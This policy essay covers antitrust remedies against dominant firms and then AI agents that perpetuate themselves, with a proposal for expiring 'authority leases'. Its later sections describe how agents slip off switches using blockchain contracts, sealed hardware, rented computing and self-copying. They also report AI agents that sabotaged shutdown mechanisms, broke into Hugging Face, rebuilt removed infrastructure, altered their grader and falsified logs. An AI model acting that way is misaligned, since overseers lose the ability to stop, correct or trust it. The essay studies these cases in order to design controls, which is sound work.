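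A reasonable democratic objection to term limits is that enforcing them overrides voters when most still want the same leader. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limit* describes such limits as a way for a country to restrict in advance its own ability to keep a popular leader. The objection is weaker where the leader controls the press and the courts, because nobody can be sure what voters want. In 2015, 98.9% of Rwandan voters officially supported letting Paul Kagame run again, a result that reflects Rwanda's politics more than his popularity.

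A good compromise is to let a country relax its term limit but only for future leaders, as South Korea's constitution does. Politicians there often propose replacing the single five-year term, but Versteeg and colleagues found no proposal that would have let the sitting president serve longer.

Zimbabwe's constitution similarly bars an extension from benefiting anyone who has already held the office. The 2026 act nonetheless contains a clause applying it to the current president, according to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026). President Mnangagwa signed the act without holding a referendum. The legal group Veritas argues in *CONSTITUTION WATCH 8/2026* (2026) that the act needed one and is therefore not in force, and its reading of the constitution is persuasive.

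## Breaking up or restraining dominant firms

Dominant firms face no equivalent of a term limit, because no law sets a date on which they must give up their markets. Antitrust law usually restrains a dominant firm only after a challenger proves in court that the firm broke the law, or after the firm agrees to settle. If nobody sues, or the case fails, the firm keeps its position.

### How a dominant firm stays dominant

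AT&T, the American telephone company, used most of the known methods of staying dominant. It and its affiliates, together known as the Bell System, lost their most important patents in 1893 and 1894. By 1902, independent companies had 1.05 million telephones in use and Bell had 1.32 million, about 56% of the total. Yet Bell's share grew to 66% in 1922, based on figures in Scherer's *Technological Innovation and Monopolization* (2006).

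A telephone becomes more useful as it reaches more people, which economists call a network effect. AT&T owned the long-distance lines and for years refused to connect competing local companies to them, so customers who wanted to call distant cities had good reason to choose AT&T's Bell companies. Competitors that could not connect were more willing to sell, and AT&T bought many of them. AT&T also owned the equipment maker Western Electric and long kept it from supplying rivals. The same danger would arise if many organisations depended on one AI supplier.

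Federal agencies also helped AT&T. After the Second World War it persuaded the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to reserve key radio frequencies for common carriers such as itself, which held back companies building their own microwave networks. When the Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T, the Defense Department lobbied against a break-up because it considered the Bell System vital to national defence.

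Google's search engine benefits from a similar loop. More users give it more data, which improves its results and attracts more users. Search profits also help Google pay Apple and others to make its engine the default on their devices and browsers. These payments came to more than $26 billion in 2021, and a smaller search engine would struggle to match them.

### What the challenger has to prove

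Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes it illegal to monopolise a market, but having a monopoly is not illegal in itself. Crandall (2001), in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, explains what the government must show. In outline, a case goes as follows:

1. The enforcer defines the market by asking which products customers treat as substitutes. A firm that sells one of many substitutes cannot raise its price much.
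2. It shows that the firm has monopoly power, meaning the power to raise prices or exclude competitors. The evidence includes market share, profits and how hard it is for new firms to enter.
3. It shows that the firm won or kept this power by excluding competitors. A firm that succeeded through "superior skill, foresight, and industry", as Judge Learned Hand put it in 1945, has not broken the law.
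4. It persuades the court to order a remedy that will restore competition, and then defends that remedy on appeal.

If an enforcer has an 80% chance of completing each step it reaches, its chance of completing all four is 0.8^4, or about 41%. With an expiry date, the firm would have to win instead of the enforcer.

Somebody must also want to bring the case. As Olson's theory would predict, customers who each lose a little rarely organise, so the pressure often comes from competitors. MCI, a long-distance company that AT&T had tried to shut out, helped persuade the government to sue AT&T in 1974. A monopolist that has already bought or ruined its competitors will face fewer complaints. Journalists can also create pressure. Ida Tarbell's articles about Standard Oil created much of the momentum for the suits against it, according to the Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil*.

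Some reformers would drop the third step. *Submission from Robert Lande* proposes sanctions on all monopolies, whether or not they did anything wrong, because customers pay too much either way. *The Problem of Bigness*, by Lamoreaux, prefers to police how large firms treat competitors, so that the law does not punish firms that grew by innovating. Lande is right about the harm to customers, but a firm that expected sanctions for winning would have less reason to improve its products, and judges would have to decide how much success was too much. Requiring proof of bad conduct seems better for ordinary firms, although it means some entrenched monopolies will survive.

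### Choosing a remedy

There are three main remedies. Divestiture makes a firm sell or spin off part of its business. Compulsory licensing makes it share patents or other intellectual property. Conduct rules ban practices such as exclusive contracts, or require the firm to treat competitors fairly.

Divestiture is the most disruptive remedy, but it is the only one that removes the firm's reason to misbehave. A local telephone company that owns an equipment maker gains by favouring that maker's products. After divestiture, it loses that incentive and can buy the best equipment. Conduct rules leave the incentive in place, so a court has to keep watching for new ways around them. Licensing helps only if patents kept competitors out.

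Crandall reviewed the civil monopolisation cases that the US government won or settled between 1890 and 1996. Of 336 cases, 51% ended in conduct rules, 21% in compulsory licensing and 28% in structural remedies, a category that includes limits on which businesses a firm may enter. Courts ordered divestiture or dissolution in 63 cases, but 43 of these involved firms that had co-ordinated with one another and 17 involved mergers. Only three involved a single firm that had neither co-ordinated with others nor merged. It is much easier to dissolve a price-fixing association, or separate two recently merged companies, than to divide a firm that has always operated as one.

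### Standard Oil

By 1880 Standard Oil had acquired at least 80% of American refining capacity. It used its pipelines and its deals with railways to keep competitors out. The Justice Department sued in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that broke the company into 34 pieces.

Standard's shareholders received stakes in all of the successor companies, so John D. Rockefeller, who had owned about a quarter of the parent, owned about a quarter of each. At first the successors mostly kept to their old territories and competed little. Their shares rose from 675 to 990 between September 1912 and February 1914, a gain of 47%, according to Global Financial Data's *Goodbye to a Legacy*. Investors clearly did not expect competition to destroy the profits. Demand for petrol was also rising fast, as American car production had grown from 43,000 in 1907 to 356,000 in 1912.

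Crandall finds that the break-up of Standard Oil had no discernible effect on prices or output. He argues that competition was already growing because new oil fields in Texas, Oklahoma and California were too large for Standard to control. Its share of refining capacity fell from 82% to 64% in roughly the first twelve years of the century, and its share of fuel oil sales fell from 85% in 1899 to 31% in 1906–11. Crandall had worked as a consultant for Microsoft, which was fighting a break-up when he wrote, but the market-share figures come from a standard history of the industry.

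The case for the break-up rests more on innovation. Around 1909 William Burton, who worked for Standard's Indiana subsidiary, found a way to get much more petrol from each barrel of crude oil. The subsidiary asked headquarters for $1 million to develop the process, but headquarters refused because it thought the invention too dangerous. Scherer recounts that the project went ahead only after the subsidiary became independent. By 1920 refiners had used the process to make 91 million barrels of petrol.

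Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, also estimate that patenting in oil-related fields rose by 14.9% relative to similar fields after Standard Oil's break-up in 1911 (95% confidence interval 5.3% to 24.6%). Some of this gain could come from how they chose the fields. They counted a field as oil-related if it had at least one oil patent in the 1930s, so fields that grew after the break-up were more likely to qualify. The growth of the car industry could explain some of the rest. Burton's story is better evidence that Standard had held back a useful invention, but it covers only one invention.

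Several of Standard Oil's successor companies later recombined. Standard Oil of New Jersey and Standard Oil of New York, by then called Exxon and Mobil, merged in 1999, and BP bought the Ohio and Indiana companies, as *Successors of Standard Oil* describes. These mergers did not restore the old monopoly because the world market had many other large producers.

### AT&T's patents

The 1949 suit against AT&T ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court-approved settlement. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its existing patents free of charge and stay out of other industries. The licensing requirement covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents in force, most of them from AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs.

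In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2017), Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues compared these patents with similar ones that belonged to other companies. To measure how much later inventions built on each group, they counted citations from later patents. Citations to Bell's patents by other companies rose by 17% over the first five years. The rise was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% among large, old companies. In another version of the analysis, the overall rise was 7%, so its size is uncertain.

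The researchers found no increase in telecommunications equipment, the market the suit was about. Bell's local companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect other manufacturers' telephones. Competitors could now use Bell's inventions but had hardly anyone to sell to. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion in the published version of the study.

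The economist Arnold Kling relays the objection that cancelling almost any large group of patents would help later inventors, but the prospect of patents motivates companies to pay for research. This is a good reason to weigh the gain against the research that might be lost. The harm to AT&T's own research was probably small because regulators set its prices to guarantee it a return. A company without that guarantee might cut research more.

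### The 1984 break-up

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, accusing it of using its local networks to shut out other long-distance companies and equipment makers. AT&T agreed to a break-up in January 1982. On 1 January 1984 its local telephone business became seven independent regional companies, the "Baby Bells", which had to give all long-distance companies equal access to their networks.

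The share of equipment that the Baby Bells bought from Western Electric fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate that telecommunications patents by US inventors rose by 19% relative to similar technologies (confidence interval 7% to 31%), or 1,065 extra patents a year. Patenting by Bell's successors fell by 24%, or about 107 patents a year, but the number of important inventions did not fall.

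Patents are a noisy measure of innovation, and computing and telephone regulation were also changing in those years. But research spending in the industry also jumped after the break-up, and the result held when the researchers chose the comparison technologies in other ways. This is the strongest evidence in this section that a break-up can increase innovation. Some of the benefit went to foreign companies. The US had a $1.1 billion trade surplus in telecommunications equipment in 1978, but a $2.6 billion deficit by 1988.

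Crandall accepts that the break-up increased competition but calls it overkill, arguing that the FCC could have achieved the same thing by ordering equal access. Watzinger and Schnitzer reply that the FCC had tried conduct remedies for decades. Crandall's own account supports them, since he describes how the FCC tried to keep MCI out of ordinary long-distance service and then failed to manage the connections between carriers. An equal-access order was therefore a weak alternative to the break-up, because it would have needed a better regulator to work.

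A break-up lasts only as long as regulators stop the pieces from merging again. Six of the seven Baby Bells eventually combined into two companies. SBC bought two of the others in the late 1990s. In 2005 it bought what was left of AT&T and took its name, and it then bought a third Baby Bell. Two more merged into what became Verizon, and the last, US West, now belongs to Lumen. By then cable and mobile networks had given most customers another way to make calls, so the mergers did less harm than they would have done in 1984.

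### Microsoft

In 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly. They said Microsoft had set out to crush Netscape's web browser, which might have let programs run on any operating system. In June 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for its other software.

A year later an appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had broken the law but threw out the order to break it up. Jackson had not held a proper hearing on remedies, and he had talked to reporters about the case in private. The Justice Department, under a new administration, then stopped asking for a break-up and settled.

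The court approved the main terms in November 2002. Microsoft could not punish computer makers for installing rival software, and it had to disclose the technical information that other companies' programs needed to work with Windows. The decree was to last five years, but Microsoft was so slow to document some of this information that the court extended parts of the decree until May 2011.

Some observers think the case made Microsoft too cautious to crush Google when Google was small. That is plausible, because most people then reached Google through Microsoft's browser. But Windows still ran the great majority of personal computers when the decree ended. Smartphones and web-based software did more to weaken Microsoft's dominance, and nobody knows how they would have developed without the case.

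### Google's search and advertising cases

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. The government wanted him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused in September 2025, but he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. Google may still pay to be the default search engine, though each contract can last no more than a year. The judgment lasts six years.

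Mehta thought a ban on payments could hurt the phone makers and browser companies that depend on the money. He also reasoned that AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than traditional search companies had been for decades. The one-year limit works like an expiry date and gives competitors a chance to bid every year, though Google can still outbid them each time.

Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 the government argued against the decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports the states' complaint that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". In October Google asked the court to overturn the verdict itself,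 and MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) covers its arguments. The two sides jointly requested a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

A second case concerned the software that sells advertising space on websites. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised and tied together the exchange where it auctions space and the tool that publishers use to manage it. Macpherson (2026), in *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*, notes that Google built up this position partly through acquisitions. The government asked Brinkema to make Google sell the exchange. According to Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, it also asked her to make Google sell the publisher tool.

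On 2 September 2026 Brinkema ordered conduct rules rather than a sale. The rules are meant to limit Google's ability to favour its own services over competitors'. At closing arguments the previous November, she had worried that a sale would take a long time, whereas conduct rules could start quickly. Constantin (2026) reports in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* that the European Commission believes only a sale of part of the business would fix the same conduct.

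*The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) argues that both judges found serious violations but left Google able to repeat them. Vaheesan's employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. His criticism is stronger for advertising, where Google still both runs the auction and represents sellers in it, much as AT&T owned both the local network and the equipment maker. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the Justice Department praised the advertising order but left open an appeal over the judge's refusal to order a break-up.

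Conduct rules also need someone to settle disputes over what they require. In the search case, Google has already complained that the government wants measures beyond the judge's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

### Meta and the moving market

Facebook, now Meta, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) let both purchases go ahead, then sued in December 2020 to undo them. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta. The FTC had to show that Meta currently had a monopoly, whether or not it had one when it made the purchases, and Boasberg found that the company competed with TikTok and YouTube.

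The FTC has appealed and was still trying to revive the case in October 2026, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). The FTC says Meta monopolises "personal social networking services", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. Meta answers that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's (MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026)). Those figures partly reflect Meta's own choices about what its feeds show. But if users were leaving for TikTok, Meta had good reason to make those choices, which would support Boasberg's view.

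In the Meta case, delay favoured the firm. A regulator with doubts about a merger could instead approve it for, say, five years, after which the firm would have to justify keeping the acquired business. The approval would also have to require the firm to keep the two businesses separate, because it might otherwise combine them so thoroughly that nobody could split them up.

### Remedies that expire

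Many older US antitrust decrees had no end date, so they stayed in force until somebody asked a court to end them. In 1979 the Justice Department began putting a time limit, usually ten years, on new decrees. In 2018 it began reviewing nearly 1,300 old judgments, and courts have since ended hundreds of them at its request.

The best known were the Paramount decrees, which followed a 1948 Supreme Court ruling. They made the major film studios sell their cinemas and restricted how they licensed films. A court ended them in August 2020, with a two-year transition for some of the rules. By then television and streaming had greatly changed the industry. The department also reviewed the 1941 decrees that govern ASCAP and BMI, which license music to radio stations, bars and others. It left them in place in 2021, partly because so many businesses had come to rely on them, which can entrench a decree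 just as it can an agency.

A decree without an end date is especially hard to manage in an industry that changes quickly. The 1982 AT&T decree barred the Baby Bells from certain businesses unless a court gave them a waiver. They filed 35 to 40 waiver requests a year at first, and by 1993 the average pending request was about four years old. Congress ended the decree in 1996.

A firm can wait out a decree with a short term. Six years may not be long enough for a new search engine to use Google's data, build a good product and win customers. A reasonable design is a fixed term that a court can extend if the firm fails to comply, as one did with Microsoft. A firm cannot wait out a divestiture, because it does not get the business back when the decree ends.

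### Do cases come too late?

Critics say markets change faster than courts can decide cases. In 1969 the government sued IBM for monopolising the computer industry. It dropped the case 13 years later, after the head of its antitrust division found that IBM no longer sold any product it had offered in 1969. By then IBM was struggling to compete with Apple in personal computers. Standard Oil was also losing market share before its break-up, and Meta won its antitrust case largely because the market had changed.

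Defenders reply that the threat of a lawsuit changes what firms do long before a judge rules. In 1969, the year the government sued it, IBM announced that it would sell software separately from its computers, which helped an independent software industry grow. IBM also had business reasons for the change.

The transistor is a better example. AT&T began licensing its transistor patents in 1952, while the government's first suit was pending and four years before the decree. It also held symposia to teach other companies how to use the technology. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger found in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* that use of the transistor then spread dramatically, and that a later cut in royalties made no further difference. Watzinger and colleagues conclude from their study of the transistor that the lawsuit sped up its spread.

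Such concessions may not outlast the pressure that produced them. In 1913, under threat of an antitrust suit, AT&T promised to stop buying competing telephone companies and to connect its lines to theirs. The Justice Department released AT&T from the promise in 1921, partly because some independent companies wanted to sell. The number of independent telephones peaked the next year, while the number in AT&T's Bell System rose from 9.5 million to 13.7 million by 1927.

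The threat also depends on what a firm stands to lose. Suppose illegal contracts earn a firm an extra $2 billion a year and a case takes eight years. If the court then only bans the contracts, the firm keeps $16 billion, less its legal costs. Customers and competitors can sue for three times their losses, and a government victory makes such suits easier to win. Without these suits, a firm that expected only conduct rules could do better by breaking the law and fighting the case for as long as possible.

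## Recognising self-perpetuation in AI systems and AI-run organisations

The institutions described so far depend on people to run them, and people retire, fall out and die, but an AI system can keep working after everyone who set it up has gone. It is self-perpetuating if its own workings keep it going whether or not anyone still wants it. As with other institutions, long service alone does not make a system self-perpetuating, since a hospital may renew its scheduling software every year because it works well.

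An AI agent can outlast the model it runs on, much as Mexico's PRI outlasted each of its presidents. A firm can replace the model but keep the agent's instructions, memory and accounts.

It helps to separate four cases:

| Case | What keeps it going | What would stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orphaned agent | A schedule, working permissions and a bill that somebody still pays | Someone notices it and removes its access |
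| Indispensable system | The organisation can no longer do the work without it | A working substitute |
| Self-funding agent | Income or savings that pay for its computing | An empty wallet, or suppliers that refuse its business |
| System that avoids being stopped | Its own actions to prevent or undo a shutdown | A control it cannot interfere with |

One system can fit several rows. Only a system that avoids being stopped needs anything like a motive, and only in the sense that it chooses some actions because they keep it running. It need not be conscious or afraid of death.

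### Agents left running

Many AI agents work from a standing instruction. They start on a schedule or when an event triggers them, read new information and act. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) points out that an agent stores the instruction but not the purpose behind it, so it keeps running after the person who set it up has moved on.

Such an agent, like a permanent law, continues by default. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, and each year a fifth of those that still have an owner lose theirs because an employee leaves or changes jobs without handing them over. After three years, about 490 agents will have no owner (1 − 0.8^3 ≈ 49%). Switching one off saves little and might break something nobody remembers, so it is easy to put off.

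Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved AI agents at work, but only a fifth had a set procedure for retiring old ones. They warn that the figures are rough, because the survey was done for a company that sells control tools. The lack of a retirement procedure is more relevant here, since an unapproved agent may still have an attentive owner.

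*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes ending an agent's current session from permanently removing its identity and permissions. If a company only ends the session, the agent's registration and access rights may remain, and an attacker could use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving every agent a named owner and an expiry date.

### Systems that an organisation cannot do without

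An organisation can have the legal right and the technical means to switch a system off, but depend on it too much to do so. Suppose an insurer replaces 100 claims handlers with an AI system and later finds that it treats some customers unfairly. Recruiting and training new staff might take six months, and claims would go unpaid in the meantime. Managers will be tempted to patch the system and keep it, and the longer they do, the fewer people will remember how to do the work.

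Similarly, Carpenter and Lewis argued that politicians hesitate to close government agencies partly because closure is expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that organisations give control to AI "one delegation at a time" rather than having AI take it from them. They distinguish technical control, which is whether anyone can stop a system, from institutional control, which requires an identifiable person with the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it.

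Outsiders come to depend on AI systems too, and users can become attached to a particular model and press for it to be kept. Companies that supply computing to an AI developer also have good financial reason to want its models in use for years. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that the AI company Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

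This case rests more on analogy than on measurement, but an organisation can test its dependence on an AI system by switching it off for a day and seeing what stops. A short test will miss problems that take weeks to appear, but it is still better evidence than a written procedure, because nobody knows whether they can stop a system until they have tried.

### Agents that pay their own way

An orphaned agent usually ends when somebody stops paying its bills. An agent that earns money can escape that check. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels of independence:

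1. A human sponsor supplies the agent's accounts, money and computing, and can stop it by withdrawing them.
2. The agent earns enough to cover its costs but runs on a single host, which can shut it down.
3. The agent copies itself to other hosts, so shutting down one copy does not end the rest.
4. The agent also changes its own methods when markets or rules change.

An agent can support itself only if it expects to earn at least as much as it spends on model use, computer rental, tools, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model that costs about $1 an hour to run. An agent that earned that much and ran that model around the clock would make about $32 a week before other expenses ($200 − $168). The figures come from the agent's developer and the model's maker, so they show only that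 breaking even is conceivable.

Copying makes an agent harder to remove, but only if new copies appear faster than others can shut them down. Suppose there are 100 copies, and they add 12.5% to their number each week. If hosts and authorities remove 10% a week, there will be about 360 copies after a year. If they remove 20%, about two will remain. Hosts and authorities would not need to find every copy at once, although the last few might be the hardest to find.

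In April 2026 Qu and colleagues wrote that no fully self-sovereign agent yet existed. Their evidence included a test in which a leading agent succeeded at only 2.5% of freelance jobs. That result dates from 2025, and agents have improved considerably since.

### How an agent can lose its off switch

Most agents run on ordinary cloud services, which leave at least two off switches. As Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, explain, the owner can stop the agent at any moment, and the company that supplies the model can ban the account. Some developers try to remove both switches with three technologies:

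- Blockchain programs: a public blockchain is a shared record that thousands of independent computers keep and check. A program stored on it, called a smart contract, can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. Its author cannot change or recall it unless the code allows that.
- Sealed hardware: a trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read. An agent can create a secret key there that controls its money, and nobody else can copy the key. The hardware can also prove which program it is running.
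- Rented computing: networks of independent owners rent out their processors for cryptocurrency, without a central company that approves customers. An agent that loses one host can pay another.

The developers and founders whom Hu and colleagues interviewed liked that these tools resist censorship and prevent an operator from secretly manipulating the agent. But sealed hardware guarantees only that a program runs as written, and the same protection makes the agent's bad decisions harder to correct.

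Hu and Rong (2026) argue in *Sovereign Agents* that no single party may be able to stop an agent built with all three technologies. They treat this as a matter of degree, which seems right. A machine's owner can unplug it even without being able to read what is inside. Some companies that issue cryptocurrencies can freeze an agent's holdings. In 2016, after an attacker drained money from an investment fund called The DAO, most users of the Ethereum blockchain accepted a disputed change to the whole network to recover it. Such an agent can therefore still be stopped, but it is entrenched because stopping it may take the agreement of many people.

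### What happened at Spore.fun

Spore.fun is the best-documented attempt to build self-funding agents. Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, which rents out sealed hardware, launched it in December 2024. Each agent issues a meme coin, a cryptocurrency whose price depends almost entirely on attention. The agent promotes the coin on the social network X and uses the proceeds to pay for computing. If the coin's total value reaches $500,000, the agent can create offspring with slightly different settings. If the coin doesn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent self-destructs.

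Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, followed the experiment for four months and held two interviews with its developers. They found that the agents issued coins, paid for computing and reproduced. The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations, but by May 2025 only the original was still running. Its wallet held about $114,000, which at $1 an hour would buy 13 years of computing if the money kept its value. An agent with savings could therefore keep running after its income stopped, much as an endowed institution can.

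The agents had a lot of human help. Automated traders bought up the new coins as soon as they appeared, so the developers changed the launch process twice to protect the offspring. X could suspend the agents' accounts, and the developers kept a "kill switch" that could end any agent.

Later papers make the agents sound more independent. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong write that even the developers cannot terminate a running Spore.fun agent. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that agents already operate with no human able to stop them. The developers may have given up their ability to shut the agents down since 2025, but the earlier study deserves more weight because it draws on direct observation and interviews with the developers.

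### Agents that outlive their principals

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) asks what happens to a self-funding agent when its principal dies. It describes Spore.fun as an existing system whose agents hold their own wallets, cover their own costs and reproduce. It argues that, because of how the technology works, an agent on a blockchain cannot die but only go bankrupt, and that anyone could revive it decades later by adding money.

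That may be true of some agents, but Spore.fun is poor evidence for it. Its failed agents destroyed themselves under its rules, and its developers were alive and intervening. Hu and Fangting document no agent that has continued after its owner's death, and they only predict that, with nobody correcting it, such an agent's behaviour would drift towards whatever kept it solvent.

The rest of the paper is openly fiction. It presents a technical standard dated 20 February 2035 that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. A registry would confirm the owner's death, and the heir would take over. If there were no heir, the community would vote to choose a new owner.

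Hu and Fangting then describe three hypothetical ways people and agents might defeat the standard. A thief could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead, an heir could arrange a real death, or an agent could hire people to pass identity checks for it and become its own heir. The last resembles the way medieval monasteries had friends hold land for them. A rule that requires a human owner is weak if anyone can supply a nominal one.

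### Dean Ball's four conditions

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that self-sovereign agents are inevitable. He credits the idea to Dawn Song, one of Qu's co-authors, and lists four conditions:

- operational independence: the agent decides what to do
- resource autonomy: it can obtain and pay for computing and whatever else it needs
- distributed presence: it can move between computing providers
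- adaptive capability: it can change its behaviour and make new tools as circumstances change.

Ball distinguishes self-sovereign agents from rogue ones. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ball calls them rogue because no human had approved the break-in. They were not self-sovereign, because they kept running on OpenAI's computers and did not copy themselves or look for computing power elsewhere. An ownerless agent that obeyed the law and paid its bills would be self-sovereign without being rogue.

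Ball thinks today's leading systems may already have the abilities on his list. He also says that people, some of them well funded, have told him they intend to release self-sovereign agents. That is good reason to expect attempts, but Ball is very unsure how many agents will survive, since they would have to compete for work and pay for computing. Like Qu and colleagues, he expects some to turn to crime if it pays better.

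Qu and colleagues claim, more cautiously than Ball, that cloud companies and governments can make such agents rarer but cannot rule them out. This claim is easier to defend and leaves more for policy to do. A world with a few struggling agents would be much safer than one with millions.

### Companies without members

An agent's money is more useful if a company owns it, because a company can open a bank account, sign a lease and sue. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American law already lets software control a company. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members and whose internal rules come from a private operating agreement:

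1. A person sets up an LLC as its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. She transfers the program and some money to the company.
4. She resigns, leaving a company with no members that the program controls.

The program would control a legal person, the LLC, without becoming one itself. But once the last member leaves, a model statute that many states have adopted would dissolve the LLC after 90 days without a member. Bayern reads the statute as letting the operating agreement override that rule. He has also suggested that two LLCs could own each other, so that neither would lack a member.

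Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, warned in 2018 that such entities would do best in crime and terrorism. A court cannot imprison software, so criminal penalties are a weaker deterrent for it than for people. LoPucki doubted that legislatures would close the legal gap, because states compete for incorporation fees and often do not know who controls the companies they register. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required many companies to report their real owners, but the Treasury exempted domestic companies in March 2025.

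Others doubt that the law allows memberless companies. The lawyer Matthew Scherer rejected Bayern's reading of the LLC statutes. On the more conventional reading, a company without members has 90 days to find one before it has to wind up. No court seems to have settled the question.

The doubters are probably right, since the rule is meant to end companies that have no members. But LoPucki's warning does not depend on Bayern's loophole, because a person could stay on as a member and approve whatever the program proposed. On paper, the company would be an ordinary one. Ordinary liability law may not be enough either. Werbach argues in *Agents, Inc* that tort, contract and agency law cannot by themselves settle who is responsible for what an agent does.

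### A forecast of AI-run organisations

*What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* (Benedict, 2025), an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, forecasts "AI-enabled autonomous organisations" that plan, trade and adapt with little or no human direction. Benedict, a former chief information officer of Australia's central bank, imagines one that buys stakes in a dozen firms in a morning and trades illegally on what it learns. Its owners are anonymous, so regulators cannot find anyone to hold responsible.

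He argues that regulation assumes officials can identify who made a decision, compel that person to obey, and do so within a territory. An AI-run organisation could undermine all three. This is a forecast, and Benedict said in June 2025 that organisations capable of such complex operations "aren't here yet".

His evidence on capability is out of date. He cited a simulated software company in which the best AI agent completed only 24% of its tasks, but much stronger agents now exist. His real examples include trading firms, Amazon's supply chain and Waymo's driverless cars, where AI makes many decisions inside companies that people own and manage. These examples show that AI can run large parts of an organisation, but none involves an organisation that its owners could not close.

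An organisation might also come to be run by AI gradually. A company could hand over purchasing to AI systems, then pricing, then hiring, until its directors were approving decisions they no longer understood. It would still have human members and a registered office, so a regulator who looked only for companies without members would miss it.

### Systems that act to avoid being stopped

AI systems might resist being stopped even if they do not value their own existence. According to Ball, a capable agent with a long-term objective may find it rational to preserve its money, its computing and copies of itself, because losing them would frustrate that objective. An agent told to finish a project might therefore treat a shutdown as another obstacle.

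Some observed behaviour fits this argument. In 2025 tests, the research group Palisade found that several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when instructed not to. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in 2026 OpenAI's test agents rebuilt a shared message board after it had been removed.

Neither case shows that a system wants to survive. The models in Palisade's tests had a task to finish, and restoring a way to communicate is different from resisting a shutdown. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in also did not copy themselves, which counts against a general drive to survive, although they may not have expected anyone to shut them down.

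Anthropic's published rules forbid its models from ever resisting shutdown, and Microsoft AI proposed a similar rule in September 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome such rules but note that they do not specify who controls the off switch or who decides to use it. An operator also needs to know whether the switch works, and can find out without knowing the system's goals. If an agent regains access that someone has removed, the control has failed.

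## Making an AI agent's authority expire

An authority lease lets an AI agent do a defined job for a defined period, after which its permission ends unless a named human renews it. The software can stay installed, but it loses its access to accounts, data and money. This is useful for orphaned agents because an off switch works only if somebody decides to use it, and they have nobody to make that decision.

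### How a lease works

Take an agent that pays a hospital's suppliers. A full lease has seven steps:

1. Register the agent. The hospital adds it to a list of every agent allowed on its systems and gives it an identity of its own, so that staff can withdraw its access without affecting anyone else's.
2. Name a human owner, who must be a person and not a department.
3. Have the owner write the purpose in one line, such as "pay approved invoices from registered suppliers".
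4. Grant only the permissions that this purpose needs. The agent has to read invoices and make payments up to a limit. It does not need to add suppliers or open patients' records.
5. Set an end date that the payment system itself enforces. A reminder in somebody's calendar is not enough.
6. Require evidence for renewal, such as error rates, security alerts and the number of times staff had to step in.
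7. When the lease ends, revoke everything the agent has delegated, including the permissions of any other agents it has put to work.

The evidence has to come from a system that the agent cannot alter. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that in July 2026 agents under evaluation at OpenAI changed the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. They also compare a proper grant of authority to a power of attorney, which is in writing, names the person who receives it, has limits and can be revoked. They say that control handed to an agent today has none of these features. That overstates the problem, because most firms can limit an agent's access and withdraw it, though few could produce a document that grants the authority.

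Registration is the weakest step, because a register misses any agent that nobody declares. The rough vendor survey cited earlier suggests such agents are common.

### The versions proposed in 2026

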